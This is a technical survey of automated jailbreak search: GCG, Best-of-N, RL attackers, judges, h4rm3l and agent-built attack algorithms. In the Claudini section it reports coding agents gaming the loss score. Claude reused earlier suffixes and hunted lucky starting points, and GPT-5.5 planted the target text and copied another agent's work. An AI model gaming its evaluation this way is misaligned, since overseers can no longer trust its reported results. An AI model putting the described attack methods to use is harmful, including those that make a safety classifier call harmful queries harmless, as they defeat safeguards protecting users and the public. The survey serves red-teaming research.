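# Automated discovery of jailbreak prompts from sparse success feedback

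## The search problem and why rare successes teach little

Developers of large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons, fraud or breaking into computers. This training makes harmful answers rarer but does not rule them out. A prompt that gets a harmful answer despite the training is called a jailbreak. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. People first red-teamed chatbots by hand, trying role-plays and odd phrasings until something worked. Automated red teaming uses a program instead, which can try thousands of prompts.

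*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 129 papers on attacks and defences and described automated attacks as a search problem. The program has a space of prompts to try, a goal for a prompt to reach, and a way of getting from one prompt to the next. The search is difficult to steer on a hard request because nearly every prompt meets the same refusal, and refusals alone don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

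### Attacker, target and judge

The search runs in a loop. The attacker (some papers write "investigator" or "red-team model") is a simple program or another language model that proposes a prompt. The target, or "victim", responds. A judge then decides whether, or how fully, the response fulfills the forbidden request. Some judges are language models with a written rubric, and others are crude rules, such as checking for a list of refusal phrases. The attacker receives the verdict and proposes another prompt.

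Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, write the aim of the loop as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\,x\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r),\ y\sim p_M(\cdot\mid x)}\big[S_r(x,y)\big]$$

Here $r$ is a written description of the behaviour to elicit, $\pi_\theta$ is the attacker with adjustable weights $\theta$, $x$ is a prompt drawn from the attacker, $y$ is a response drawn from the target $M$, $S_r(x,y)$ is the judge's score from 0 to 100, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. Training changes only the attacker's weights, and the attacker should learn to write prompts whose responses score highly on average.

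The average is taken over both the prompts the attacker samples and the responses the target samples. The target can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next, so a success may be weak evidence about the prompt that produced it.

A red team may also care less about its average score than about whether any attempt gets through. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Red-TTT* that an attacker can raise its mean score without ever finding the rare prompt that works.

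### Feedback, from rich to poor

An attacker that has the target's weights (white-box access) can compute gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each token of the prompt would raise or lower the probability of a chosen response. Gradients provide this information even when every response is a refusal, so the rarity of successes hardly hinders gradient search.

After the weights themselves, probabilities are the most useful feedback. Suppose a service hides the weights but reveals how likely the target was to begin its response in a compliant way. The attacker no longer knows in advance which change to the prompt will help, but it can try one and see whether the probability rises. A change might raise it from one in a million to one in ten thousand, an improvement the attacker couldn't detect from the responses alone because both would be the same refusal.

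With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's responses. The least informative feedback is a single yes or no per attempt. A judge can instead grade each response, so that a vague or partial answer scores higher than a refusal. The wording of a refusal can also help if it shows which part of the request triggered it. Hu and colleagues describe how PAIR and TAP, two attacks from 2023, put earlier prompts, responses and scores into the context of an attacking language model, which has to infer a better prompt from them.

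This ranking is loose, because a graded score helps only when it varies. The rubric of Burzyński and colleagues gives no credit for non-refusal alone or for generic discussion of the topic. Against a target that refuses nearly everything, a scale from 0 to 100 returns nearly all zeros and gives little more information than a yes or no. Some reinforcement-learning attackers, including Jailbreak-R1 and Auto-RT, add further rewards to compensate for this sparse feedback. Other work compares two candidate prompts using only yes-or-no answers.

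### One success in a thousand

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that outputs which earned a high reward become more probable. The variant that recurs in this field is the group-relative update, usually in the form of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The attacker writes a group of prompts for the same request, the judge scores them all, and each attempt $i$ receives an "advantage":

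$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of the attempt, $\mu$ the mean of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and prompts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. The method needs no second network to predict how good an attempt ought to be, since the group itself supplies the standard of comparison.

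Suppose one prompt in 1,000 succeeds on a request, the judge returns 1 or 0, and prompts are sampled in groups of 64, the size Burzyński and colleagues used. The probability that a group contains no success is $0.999^{64}$, or about 94%. In such a group every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are 0 too. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all 64 advantages are exactly 0. The attacker has used 64 queries, and the reward has not changed its weights. Many training set-ups also penalise drift from the original model, and that penalty still applies, but it can only pull the attacker back towards that model. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that the usual training curves can look stable while this happens.

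The success rate can be lower than one in a thousand. For their hardest tests, Burzyński and colleagues chose requests on which thousands of attempts had all failed.

The other 6% of groups nearly always contain exactly one success. With yes-or-no rewards, the advantage of a success is $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to show how much weight a lone success gets. One success among 64 attempts gets an advantage of about 7.9, and each of the 63 failures gets about −0.13. So roughly once in 16 groups, or about a thousand attempts, the attacker receives one large update towards a single prompt, which may have succeeded only by chance in the target's sampling.

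At a success rate of 20%, by contrast, a group of 64 holds about 13 successes, and the chance of none is $0.8^{64}$, less than one in a million. With 13 successes, each success gets an advantage of about 2.0 and each failure about −0.5. The update compares 13 prompts that worked with 51 that did not, and whatever the 13 have in common becomes more likely. An attempt with a 20% chance of success provides at most 0.72 bits of information, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance about 0.011, so 64 of the rare attempts together provide about as much as one attempt at 20%.

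Even groups of 256 attempts would contain no success 77% of the time, and a group needs nearly 700 attempts to have an even chance of containing one. A group in which all 64 attempts succeed also provides no training signal, because the rewards are again equal and the advantages again zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof that, with binary rewards, only groups with both successes and failures produce nonzero advantages. An attacker trained this way therefore learns only from requests of middling difficulty.

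Models that learn mathematics or long computer tasks by trial and error have the same problem. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's relative performance. Weaker models fail more problems anyway, so the correlation cannot show how much harm comes from groups of attempts that all fail. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists the remedies used in these areas: moving attempts to other tasks, dropping groups with no variation, extracting a signal from the failures, or correcting failures using a known right answer. The last has no obvious counterpart in red teaming, where nobody has an answer key of working prompts.

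### Repeated sampling, the baseline without learning

An attacker can also skip learning and just keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success within $N$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The table sets this beside the group calculation.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 64 with no success | Success within 100 tries | Success within 1,000 tries |
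|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 53% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | under 0.0001% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each try at a request has a one in a thousand chance of success, an attacker with 64 tries will probably fail, while one with 10,000 will almost certainly succeed. But when the tries are independent, the thousandth is no more likely to work than the first, and the next equally hard request takes about as many tries. To show that it learns, a method has to beat this baseline of independent tries with the same number of queries.

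The best-known version is Best-of-N, which was tested on an earlier generation of models. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests and randomly scrambled characters, switched capitals and added noise, while keeping the text readable. With up to 10,000 variants of each request, the attack succeeded on 78% of the requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% for GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time, while 100 variants raised the success rate to 41%.

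Randomly changing the spelling of a request worked better than repeating it unchanged. With 500 samples each, the altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as unaltered ones on the three models that Hughes and colleagues compared. But they found no meaningful relation between the alterations that worked and the content of the request, and when they sent successful text prompts again, the target complied only about 30% of the time. The procedure widened the range of responses until one was harmful, and it produced very little that anyone could state as a technique.

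Hughes and colleagues also fitted a power law to the attack success rate (ASR) after $N$ samples, $-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$. A fit to the first 1,000 samples predicted the success rate of text attacks at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Failures decline more slowly than the exponential rate implied by the formula above because some requests are harder to break than others. Suppose one request has a success rate of 2% per attempt and another has 0.02%. After 100 attempts, the first has been broken with a probability of 87% and the second with 2%, an average of 44%. If both had the mean rate of 1.01%, the probability would be 64%. As $N$ grows, the remaining requests are increasingly the hard ones, so progress slows. Mostly the same requests are hard for different models. Hughes and colleagues found rank correlations of typically 0.6 to 0.8 between most models in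 how hard each request was to break.

Researchers disagree about how far the curve can be extended. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) refitted the same data and found no power law for Llama 3 8B. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives a power law for weak attacks and an exponential for strong ones. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) rejects the clean power law because the exponent drifts as $N$ grows, and suspects that the exponential stretch comes from test sets with too few requests. Biroli tested only five open models of at most 9 billion parameters, and mostly added noise to the model's internal encoding of the text instead of to its letters, so the results do not resolve the question for large commercial systems. A forecast one order of magnitude beyond the data seems defensible, but longer ones depend on how difficulty is spread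 among requests that nobody has broken yet.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which an attack succeeds within a stated budget of attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled attempts succeeds; Burzyński and colleagues estimate it from 256 prompts per behaviour. Neither number is very informative without its budget. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on the small open model Vicuna: one that rewrites the request over several rounds, and DeepInception, which wraps it in nested fiction. Under the original settings, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. After the researchers limited both to five responses per request, which also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, rewriting succeeded on 16% and DeepInception on 66%.

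The common test set is *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues found that earlier papers had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, which made their results impossible to compare. Changing only the length at which the target's response was cut off could change the success rate by up to 30%. They assembled 510 harmful behaviours, fixed the response length at 512 tokens (word fragments) and trained a classifier to judge the responses. The "standard" set consists of the 200 behaviours that are plain text requests, and Hu and colleagues still used it as their benchmark in 2026. The other behaviours involve copyrighted text, added context or images.

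A shared list of requests does not settle what a judge should accept. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4. The responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, therefore asks about usefulness as well as refusal:

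$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a response that complies but has no substance.

Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses to check the judges. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were each off by about 0.01. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching ranked the attacks in roughly the reverse of the human order (rank correlation −0.39). *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also places StrongREJECT among the best judges and finds HarmBench's classifier competitive.

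Souly and colleagues suspected that many attacks score well but deliver little because jailbreaks make the target model less capable. They tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusals could not interfere. In one, they used Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. In the other, they gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions in jailbreak form. In both, the attacks that were best at suppressing refusals tended to produce worse answers. An attack that pushes a request far from ordinary language may prevent a refusal but also make the target worse at answering.

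Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases under phrase matching, but in only 2.7% when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. They inspected 50 of Vicuna's responses, and in 31 the model had translated the request back into English without answering it. They also sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. Phrase matching counted all 50 requests as successes, the stricter judge counted half, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The models were small and nobody had validated the stricter judge for this setting, but it would have to be wrong very often to explain the 93-point gap on translated requests.

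A lenient judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If an attack never works but the judge wrongly marks 1% of responses as successful, the reported success rate after 100 tries per request is about 63%. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged response by hand for this reason, but false positives still affected their results. The search on each request stopped at the first apparent success, so a false positive could end the search too early. They attribute the flattening of some of their curves to this.

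The judge's errors do more damage when the attacker learns, because it learns to exploit them. For the request with a true success rate of one in a thousand, adding the same 1% of false passes cuts the share of groups with no reported success from 94% to 49%, so training appears to be working. But about ten of every eleven rewards are false, and the update pushes the attacker towards prompts that draw rambling, off-topic or echoing responses, because the judge mistakes these for successes. The reported success rate rises as this happens.

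Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had tested their attacks on the same measure the attacks optimised, and they recommend using a separate classifier and a separate set of requests for the final test. This protects the published result but doesn't help the attacker during training. A stricter judge there removes the false rewards, but when only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 94% of the groups again contain no successes.

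## Greedy Coordinate Gradient: searching token by token with a graded signal

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which scores a prompt by the probability that the target begins its response in a compliant way. Even prompts that the target refuses get a score, so an attacker that has the target's weights can learn from them.

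GCG appends a suffix to the unchanged harmful request, 20 tokens long in the original experiments. It searches for the suffix that makes the target model most likely to begin its reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues borrowed this idea from manual jailbreaks. A model that has already produced a few words of agreement tends to continue and answer. The attacker doesn't need to know what the harmful answer would look like, and the same kind of opening suits any request.

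Write $x$ for the full input, suffix included, and $t_1,\dots,t_H$ for the tokens of the desired opening. The search tries to minimise a quantity called the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i\mid x,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole opening. A loss of 0 means the opening is certain, and each increase of 2.3 means it is ten times less probable.

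### The loss before the first success

The table below uses invented numbers to show how one suffix changes during a search. The last column gives the chance that an attacker who sampled 1,000 responses at that step would see the compliant opening at least once.

| Step | Loss | Probability of the opening | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00001% |
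| 50 | 16.1 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% |
| 100 | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 200 | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 300 | 2.3 | 1 in 10 | over 99.9% |

Over the first 100 steps, the opening becomes 100,000 times more probable and the loss halves, but an attacker who could only read the responses would almost certainly see only refusals. By step 200, the prompt succeeds one time in a thousand. Group-relative updates are mostly zero at that success rate, while GCG has had a usable signal throughout.

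### From gradient to replacement

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token of a 20-token suffix. Scoring all of them at every step would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to choose which ones to score.

The model receives each token as a list of 32,000 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in that token's place. GCG treats these numbers as if they could vary smoothly, so one backward pass can estimate how much each possible substitute at each position would raise or lower the loss. GCG shortlists the 256 most promising substitutes at each position, for a total of 5,120 swaps. It draws 512 of them at random, runs each changed prompt through the model to get its exact loss, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. It then computes a new gradient and repeats the process. Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps, or about 256,000 exact evaluations,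 for one suffix.

GCG needs the exact evaluations because a gradient is reliable only for tiny changes, and replacing a whole token is a large one. Suppose the gradient predicts that one swap will lower the loss by 0.9 and another by 0.4. When GCG evaluates both exactly, it may find that the first raises the loss by 0.2 and the second lowers it by 0.6, so it adopts the second. GCG adopts the best of the 512 candidates even when none improves on the current suffix, so the loss can rise for a while.

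Most of these parts already existed. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also used gradients to shortlist substitutes, but it chose one position in advance and tried swaps only there. GCG chooses among swaps at all positions, which accounted for most of its advantage when Zou and colleagues compared the two methods. Their test required the target to output a given harmful sentence word for word. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG succeeded on 88% of the sentences on Vicuna-7B and AutoPrompt on 25%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's small chat model, the figures were 57% and 3%.

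To build a single suffix for many requests (a universal attack), GCG adds up their losses and searches for token swaps that lower the total. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues found that this worked better than optimising for every request from the start.

Much of a finished suffix is gibberish, but one suffix contained a readable, if garbled, instruction to repeat the request with a word of agreement in front. The search had started from an arbitrary string and found a trick that people already used by hand.

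### Success and transfer in 2023

Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes optimised for a single request succeeded less often on Llama 2, in 56% of cases. Perhaps a search over many requests is less likely to get stuck on tokens that help with only one.

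The attack drew attention for its transfer, meaning its success on models it was not developed on. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models, then sent 388 test requests with these suffixes to commercial services.

| Target in 2023 | Request alone | One suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
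| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column allows four attempts per request, but PaLM-2 got eight responses to each attempt, so its 66% comes from more responses than the other models' figures. Zou and colleagues also doubted that the low figure for Claude 2 showed greater robustness. Vicuna's makers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, so a suffix optimised to break Vicuna has in effect been optimised on a rough copy of GPT-3.5. The suffixes in the table were not optimised on a similar copy of Claude.

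### Transfer to later models

GCG's success rates fell sharply on newer commercial models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports GCG success rates of 98.3% on GPT-3.5, 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used GCG for prompt injection. They hid instructions in the emails and files that an AI agent reads, to make it do something its user hadn't asked for. Injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. These target models all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released several generations since.

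GCG also performs poorly on some open models even when it has their weights. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a 5% success rate for GCG run directly on Llama-3-8B, against 77% on a Mistral model, and attributes the gap to Llama 3's safety training. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found a similar divide among 13 open models. Models trained on preferences between better and worse answers were extremely hard to jailbreak even when attacked directly, while those fine-tuned on example answers were easy to jailbreak. Transfer between models was inconsistent. The finding about preference training is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues reported on Llama 2, which Meta also trained on preferences, so it remains unclear how much such training protects a model.

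*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about transfer, that a GCG suffix optimised on a single model and a single request can be universal and transferable. Both findings could be right if most suffixes transfer badly and a few transfer well, because the result would then depend on whether researchers test a typical suffix or the best of many.

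When Zou and colleagues tracked transfer during one search, it improved over the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the open models was still falling. The later swaps fitted the suffix to peculiarities of those models. Stopping early therefore helps transfer, but an attacker can't tell when to stop from the loss on the open models.

### A compliant opening without a compliant answer

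If the desired opening is only a word of agreement, a suffix can make it more probable by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke instead. Zou and colleagues anticipated this and made the opening restate the request. But the loss still covers only the opening, so the model can produce it and then refuse, give a warning instead of an answer, or drift into nonsense.

Suppose one suffix produces the target opening in 60% of attempts, but only a tenth of those responses continue into a real answer. Another suffix produces it in 30% of attempts, and half of those responses continue. The second suffix yields a harmful answer in 15% of attempts, compared with 6% for the first, but GCG selects the first because its loss is lower.

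GCG can also miss prompts that work, because the loss stays high when the target gives a full harmful answer that doesn't start with the expected words. *AmpleGCG* (2024) points out that GCG keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss and so overlooks many successful ones generated during the search. It proposes training a model to generate many suffixes for a given request.

Early evaluations often didn't distinguish responses that only opened with agreement from those that answered the request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) lists the refusal phrases used in its check, which it took from Zou and colleagues. The check counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of these phrases, so a response that opens with agreement and continues with gibberish can pass. A complete harmful answer counts as a failure if it contains the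 word "illegal", which is on the list.

The first kind of error is much more common. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compared a phrase check with GPT-4o as judge and found that the check gave much higher success rates on every model. The check failed almost completely on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because that reasoning rarely contains a stock apology. Some of the successes that papers credited to GCG before stricter judges became common were therefore probably cases where the model produced only the opening. The paper also found that larger models were generally harder to break than smaller ones.

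GCG does not always minimise the loss well, even where the loss is the right measure. Hofer and colleagues compared it with TAP, in which a language model rewrites the attack after reading the target's responses. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, GCG's injections succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP's 45.2%, even though only GCG used the model's weights. They attribute the difference to GCG's instability at a reasonable compute budget, so a better search algorithm could improve the results.

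### Claudini: coding agents rewrite the search

Researchers can use the loss to compare search algorithms as well as suffixes. Given the same target text and the same amount of computation, the better algorithm reaches a lower loss. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had coding agents use this score to improve the algorithm. The agents wrote programs that search for attack prompts, rather than writing the prompts themselves.

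The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It started with code and results for more than 30 published attacks, including GCG. In each round it read the earlier results, proposed a new variant, wrote it in Python, ran it on a GPU and studied the loss. The loop ran without supervision, though people could step in if the agent got stuck or began to game the score.

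In one set of runs, the agents had to force models to output ten random tokens. Random text has no meaning, so an algorithm can't benefit from a phrase the model was already likely to produce. Every algorithm got $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per attack. The paper's formula counts two operations per parameter per token, so this budget allows roughly 285,000 evaluations on a model with 7 billion parameters, close to the 256,000 in an original GCG run. Claude had about 100 experiments across three small open models.

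For comparison, Panfilov and colleagues ran Optuna, a standard program for tuning numerical settings, for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier attacks. The table shows the loss on Qwen-2.5-7B, first on the random targets the agents worked with and then on held-out targets.

| Source of the algorithm | Loss on known targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier attack, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
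| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The improvements by Claude and Kimi held on new targets, though not on every model, and the difference between the two agents is too small to be meaningful. On Llama-2-7B, one of the models used in development, Claude's best algorithms ended with a loss of 4.2 or more on new targets. This was no better than ordinary GCG and worse than GCG tuned by Optuna, which reached 3.05.

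Panfilov and colleagues then tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted data. The attack had to make the model print one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. Although nobody had developed the algorithms on this model or task, the best ones from Claude and Kimi succeeded on all 50 test cases with the 70-billion-parameter version. The best tuned earlier attack succeeded on 82%. However, the attacks fed token IDs directly into the model. Some of the suffixes would split into different tokens if written out as text, so someone who can only enter text may not achieve the same success rate.

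In a separate experiment, Claude attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that judges whether a message breaks a safety policy. The forced text made the model skip its reasoning and declare the message harmless. Claude developed its algorithms on a single harmful query, with $10^{15}$ operations per attack. Panfilov and colleagues then tested them on 40 other queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times that budget. The March 2026 version of *Claudini* reported success on up to 40% of these queries, against at most 10% for earlier attacks. The later abstract on the ICML 2026 website gives 80% against less than 50%. The lead is at least 30 points in both versions, but the earlier attacks look much stronger in the second.

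In both attacks the forced text was itself the goal, either a particular word or a verdict of "harmless", so a lower loss led to more successes. It may not when the attacker wants a long and useful harmful answer, because a model can open compliantly and still not provide one. Panfilov and colleagues also reduced every earlier attack to its bare search procedure, which removed features that some attacks included to correct GCG's objective, such as a penalty on likely refusals or a reward from a model that judges harmfulness. An attack that ranks low in their comparison may therefore still be a good way to jailbreak a chatbot.

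### Known parts and new ones

An agent can raise a graded score without improving the attack, just as it can satisfy a lenient judge. After about 95 versions in the first safeguard run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to game the score. It searched for lucky random starting points, and it started each run from the best suffix of the previous one, which cut the reported loss from about 1.2 to 0.03 without helping on new queries. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut within eight attempts. The suffix was longer than the text it had to make the model produce, so the agent put that text into the starting suffix. The loss was very low, even on new targets, but the resulting algorithm did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the tuned earlier attacks. In a run that started from GCG alone instead of all the published attacks, GPT-5.5 noticed Claude's experiments on the same machines and began to build on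 Claude's solutions, until the researchers stopped it and resumed from an earlier point.

Panfilov and colleagues say that they saw no fundamental novelty in the legitimate improvements, and that Claude mainly recombined published ideas. Their record of versions supports this. In the safeguard run, Claude merged two earlier attacks: MAC, which averages gradients over successive steps, and TAO, which has a different rule for choosing substitutes. Each had reached a loss of about 4.2 on its own, and the merged version reached 1.8. Gradually making the choice of substitutes less random lowered the loss to 1.2. In the random-target run, the largest drop, from 4.2 to 0.5, came from combining ADC, which works with blends of tokens and gradually forces them back to single ones, with the gradient rescaling from LSGM, a variant of GCG. These figures are the best of several versions with adjusted settings,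 so tuning accounts for part of each gain.

The agents added some new elements, mostly ways to escape when the search stalls. In the random-target run, these never beat the best recombination. But in a second safeguard run, the strongest legitimate algorithm repeatedly scrambled a few tokens of its best suffix and searched again from there, a method long known in other fields as iterated local search. In independent runs on random targets, Claude and Kimi arrived at the same combination of ADC and LSGM, and their versions differed essentially only in settings.

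Panfilov and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, and suspect that the set-up limited new ideas. Every experiment ran a complete attack and returned a single loss at the end, whereas a human researcher would test half-formed ideas and look into why they failed.

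## h4rm3l and Adaptive Instruction Composition: combining listed techniques

Greedy Coordinate Gradient needs the target's weights. An attacker with only black-box access can instead start from techniques people have already found, such as role-play or encoding the request, and learn which work on a given target. If some of these techniques occasionally succeed, the attacker has early successes to learn from.

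### A bandit with three options

Choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs is called a bandit problem, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never find a better one, but constantly testing new machines wastes money on bad ones. An attacker with a limited number of queries faces the same tradeoff.

Suppose an attacker has tried three techniques on one target, with these invented results:

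| Technique | Successes | Failures | Estimated success rate | Chance of being tried next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3 | 7 | 33% | 52% |
| Translation | 0 | 10 | 8% | 2% |
| Encoding | 0 | 1 | 33% | 46% |

The last two columns come from Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over each technique's possible success rates. Following *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012), every technique starts at Beta(1,1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second. Role-play is now at Beta(4,8), translation at Beta(1,11) and encoding at Beta(1,2). The algorithm draws one random rate from each distribution and tries the technique with the highest draw. The draw is a possible success rate, and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns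 against the common mistake of reading it as a simulated success or failure.

Thompson sampling gives encoding a 46% chance of being tried next even though its only attempt failed, because one failure is weak evidence that its true success rate is low. An attacker who chose by observed success rate alone would abandon it. If encoding fails four more times, its chance drops to 13% and role-play's rises to 83%.

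A bandit still needs successes to learn which techniques work. A technique that works one time in a thousand will usually fail 100 times in a row, and its record is then the same as that of a technique that never works.

### h4rm3l: attacks as short programs

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small programming language for jailbreaks. Its building blocks, called primitives, each transform a text. One encodes the request in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Others translate the request, split it into pieces or wrap it in a role-play. Many have parameters, such as the language to translate into or the share of characters to delete. A program chains several primitives in a fixed order and works on any request, so researchers can measure its success rate over many requests.

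The library has about 30 primitives, and two of them are generic. One adds any chosen text before or after the request, and the other runs any Python function on the request. Together, these two can express every attack that works by changing the text of a prompt.

In each round, a language model receives 15 example programs from a pool and writes 20 new ones. The synthesiser applies each valid new program to five randomly chosen harmful requests, sends the results to the target, and has GPT-4 judge the responses. Programs that score above the pool's average join the pool. The pool started with 22 published or handmade attacks, including suffixes that Zou and colleagues had found with GCG.

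The bandit decides which examples the language model sees. In the version that worked best, the synthesiser draws each example's selection probability from

$$\text{Beta}\big(\lambda t s,\ \lambda t(1-s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the example's success rate, $t$ the number of the round and $\lambda$ a constant. The mean of this distribution is always $s$, and its spread shrinks as $t$ grows. For a program with a success rate of 60%, the standard deviation is about 20 percentage points when $\lambda t$ is 5 and about 7 when it is 50. Weaker programs therefore often serve as examples in early rounds and rarely do later.

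In the three-option example, a distribution narrowed only when new results came in. Here it narrows every round, although each synthesised program's score is still based on the same five requests, which makes it noisy. A program with a true success rate of 40% has a 1% chance of succeeding on all five, so some of the perfect scores among the nearly 2,000 programs in a run are probably due to luck.

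### Success rates on the models of 2024

Doumbouya and colleagues retested the ten highest-scoring programs for each of six targets on 50 requests. The table compares the best of the 22 starting attacks with the best of the 60 synthesised programs, regardless of which target each program was developed for.

| Target | Best starting attack | Best synthesised program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 88% |
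| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 82% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 44% |
| Llama-3-70B | 58% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28% | 74% |

Anthropic noticed the harmful traffic and put extra filters on the researchers' account before this test, so the Claude figures aren't comparable with the others. Developers have since replaced all six models several times.

The synthesiser made faster progress where the starting attacks already worked. On GPT-4o, the average score of its 20 best programs passed 80% within ten rounds. On Llama-3-8B, where no starting attack exceeded 28%, passing 80% took more than 60 rounds.

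The judge was fairly lenient about what counted as harmful. It agreed with the consensus of human raters on 78% of a sample of 122 responses, and the raters counted any willingness to comply as harmful. One response they marked as harmful promised to write a virus but contained no code. A judge that required specific and convincing help, as StrongREJECT does, would probably give lower success rates.

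The comparison of methods on GPT-4o is more informative than the headline rates. The bandit's ten best programs had an average success rate of 80%, compared with 70% when the synthesiser picked its examples at random. A second bandit, which favoured examples that had led to high-scoring programs, reached 71%. Random selection did this well partly because only above-average programs entered the pool, so it also built on earlier successes. With ten programs per method, the ten-point gap could also be due to chance.

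Removing the named primitives had a much larger effect than changing how the synthesiser chose its examples. When Doumbouya and colleagues gave the language model the same starting attacks, written as longer code using only the two generic primitives, the average fell to 26%. Short parts with descriptive names are apparently much easier for a language model to recombine.

### WildTeaming: a longer list, combined at random

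*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected a much longer list of techniques from ordinary users. The researchers took prompts that a moderation filter had flagged in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They identified 35 techniques by hand in about 200 of these prompts, then had GPT-4 look for the same techniques and new ones in nearly 17,000. This produced about 105,000 descriptions of techniques, which fell into about 5,700 groups.

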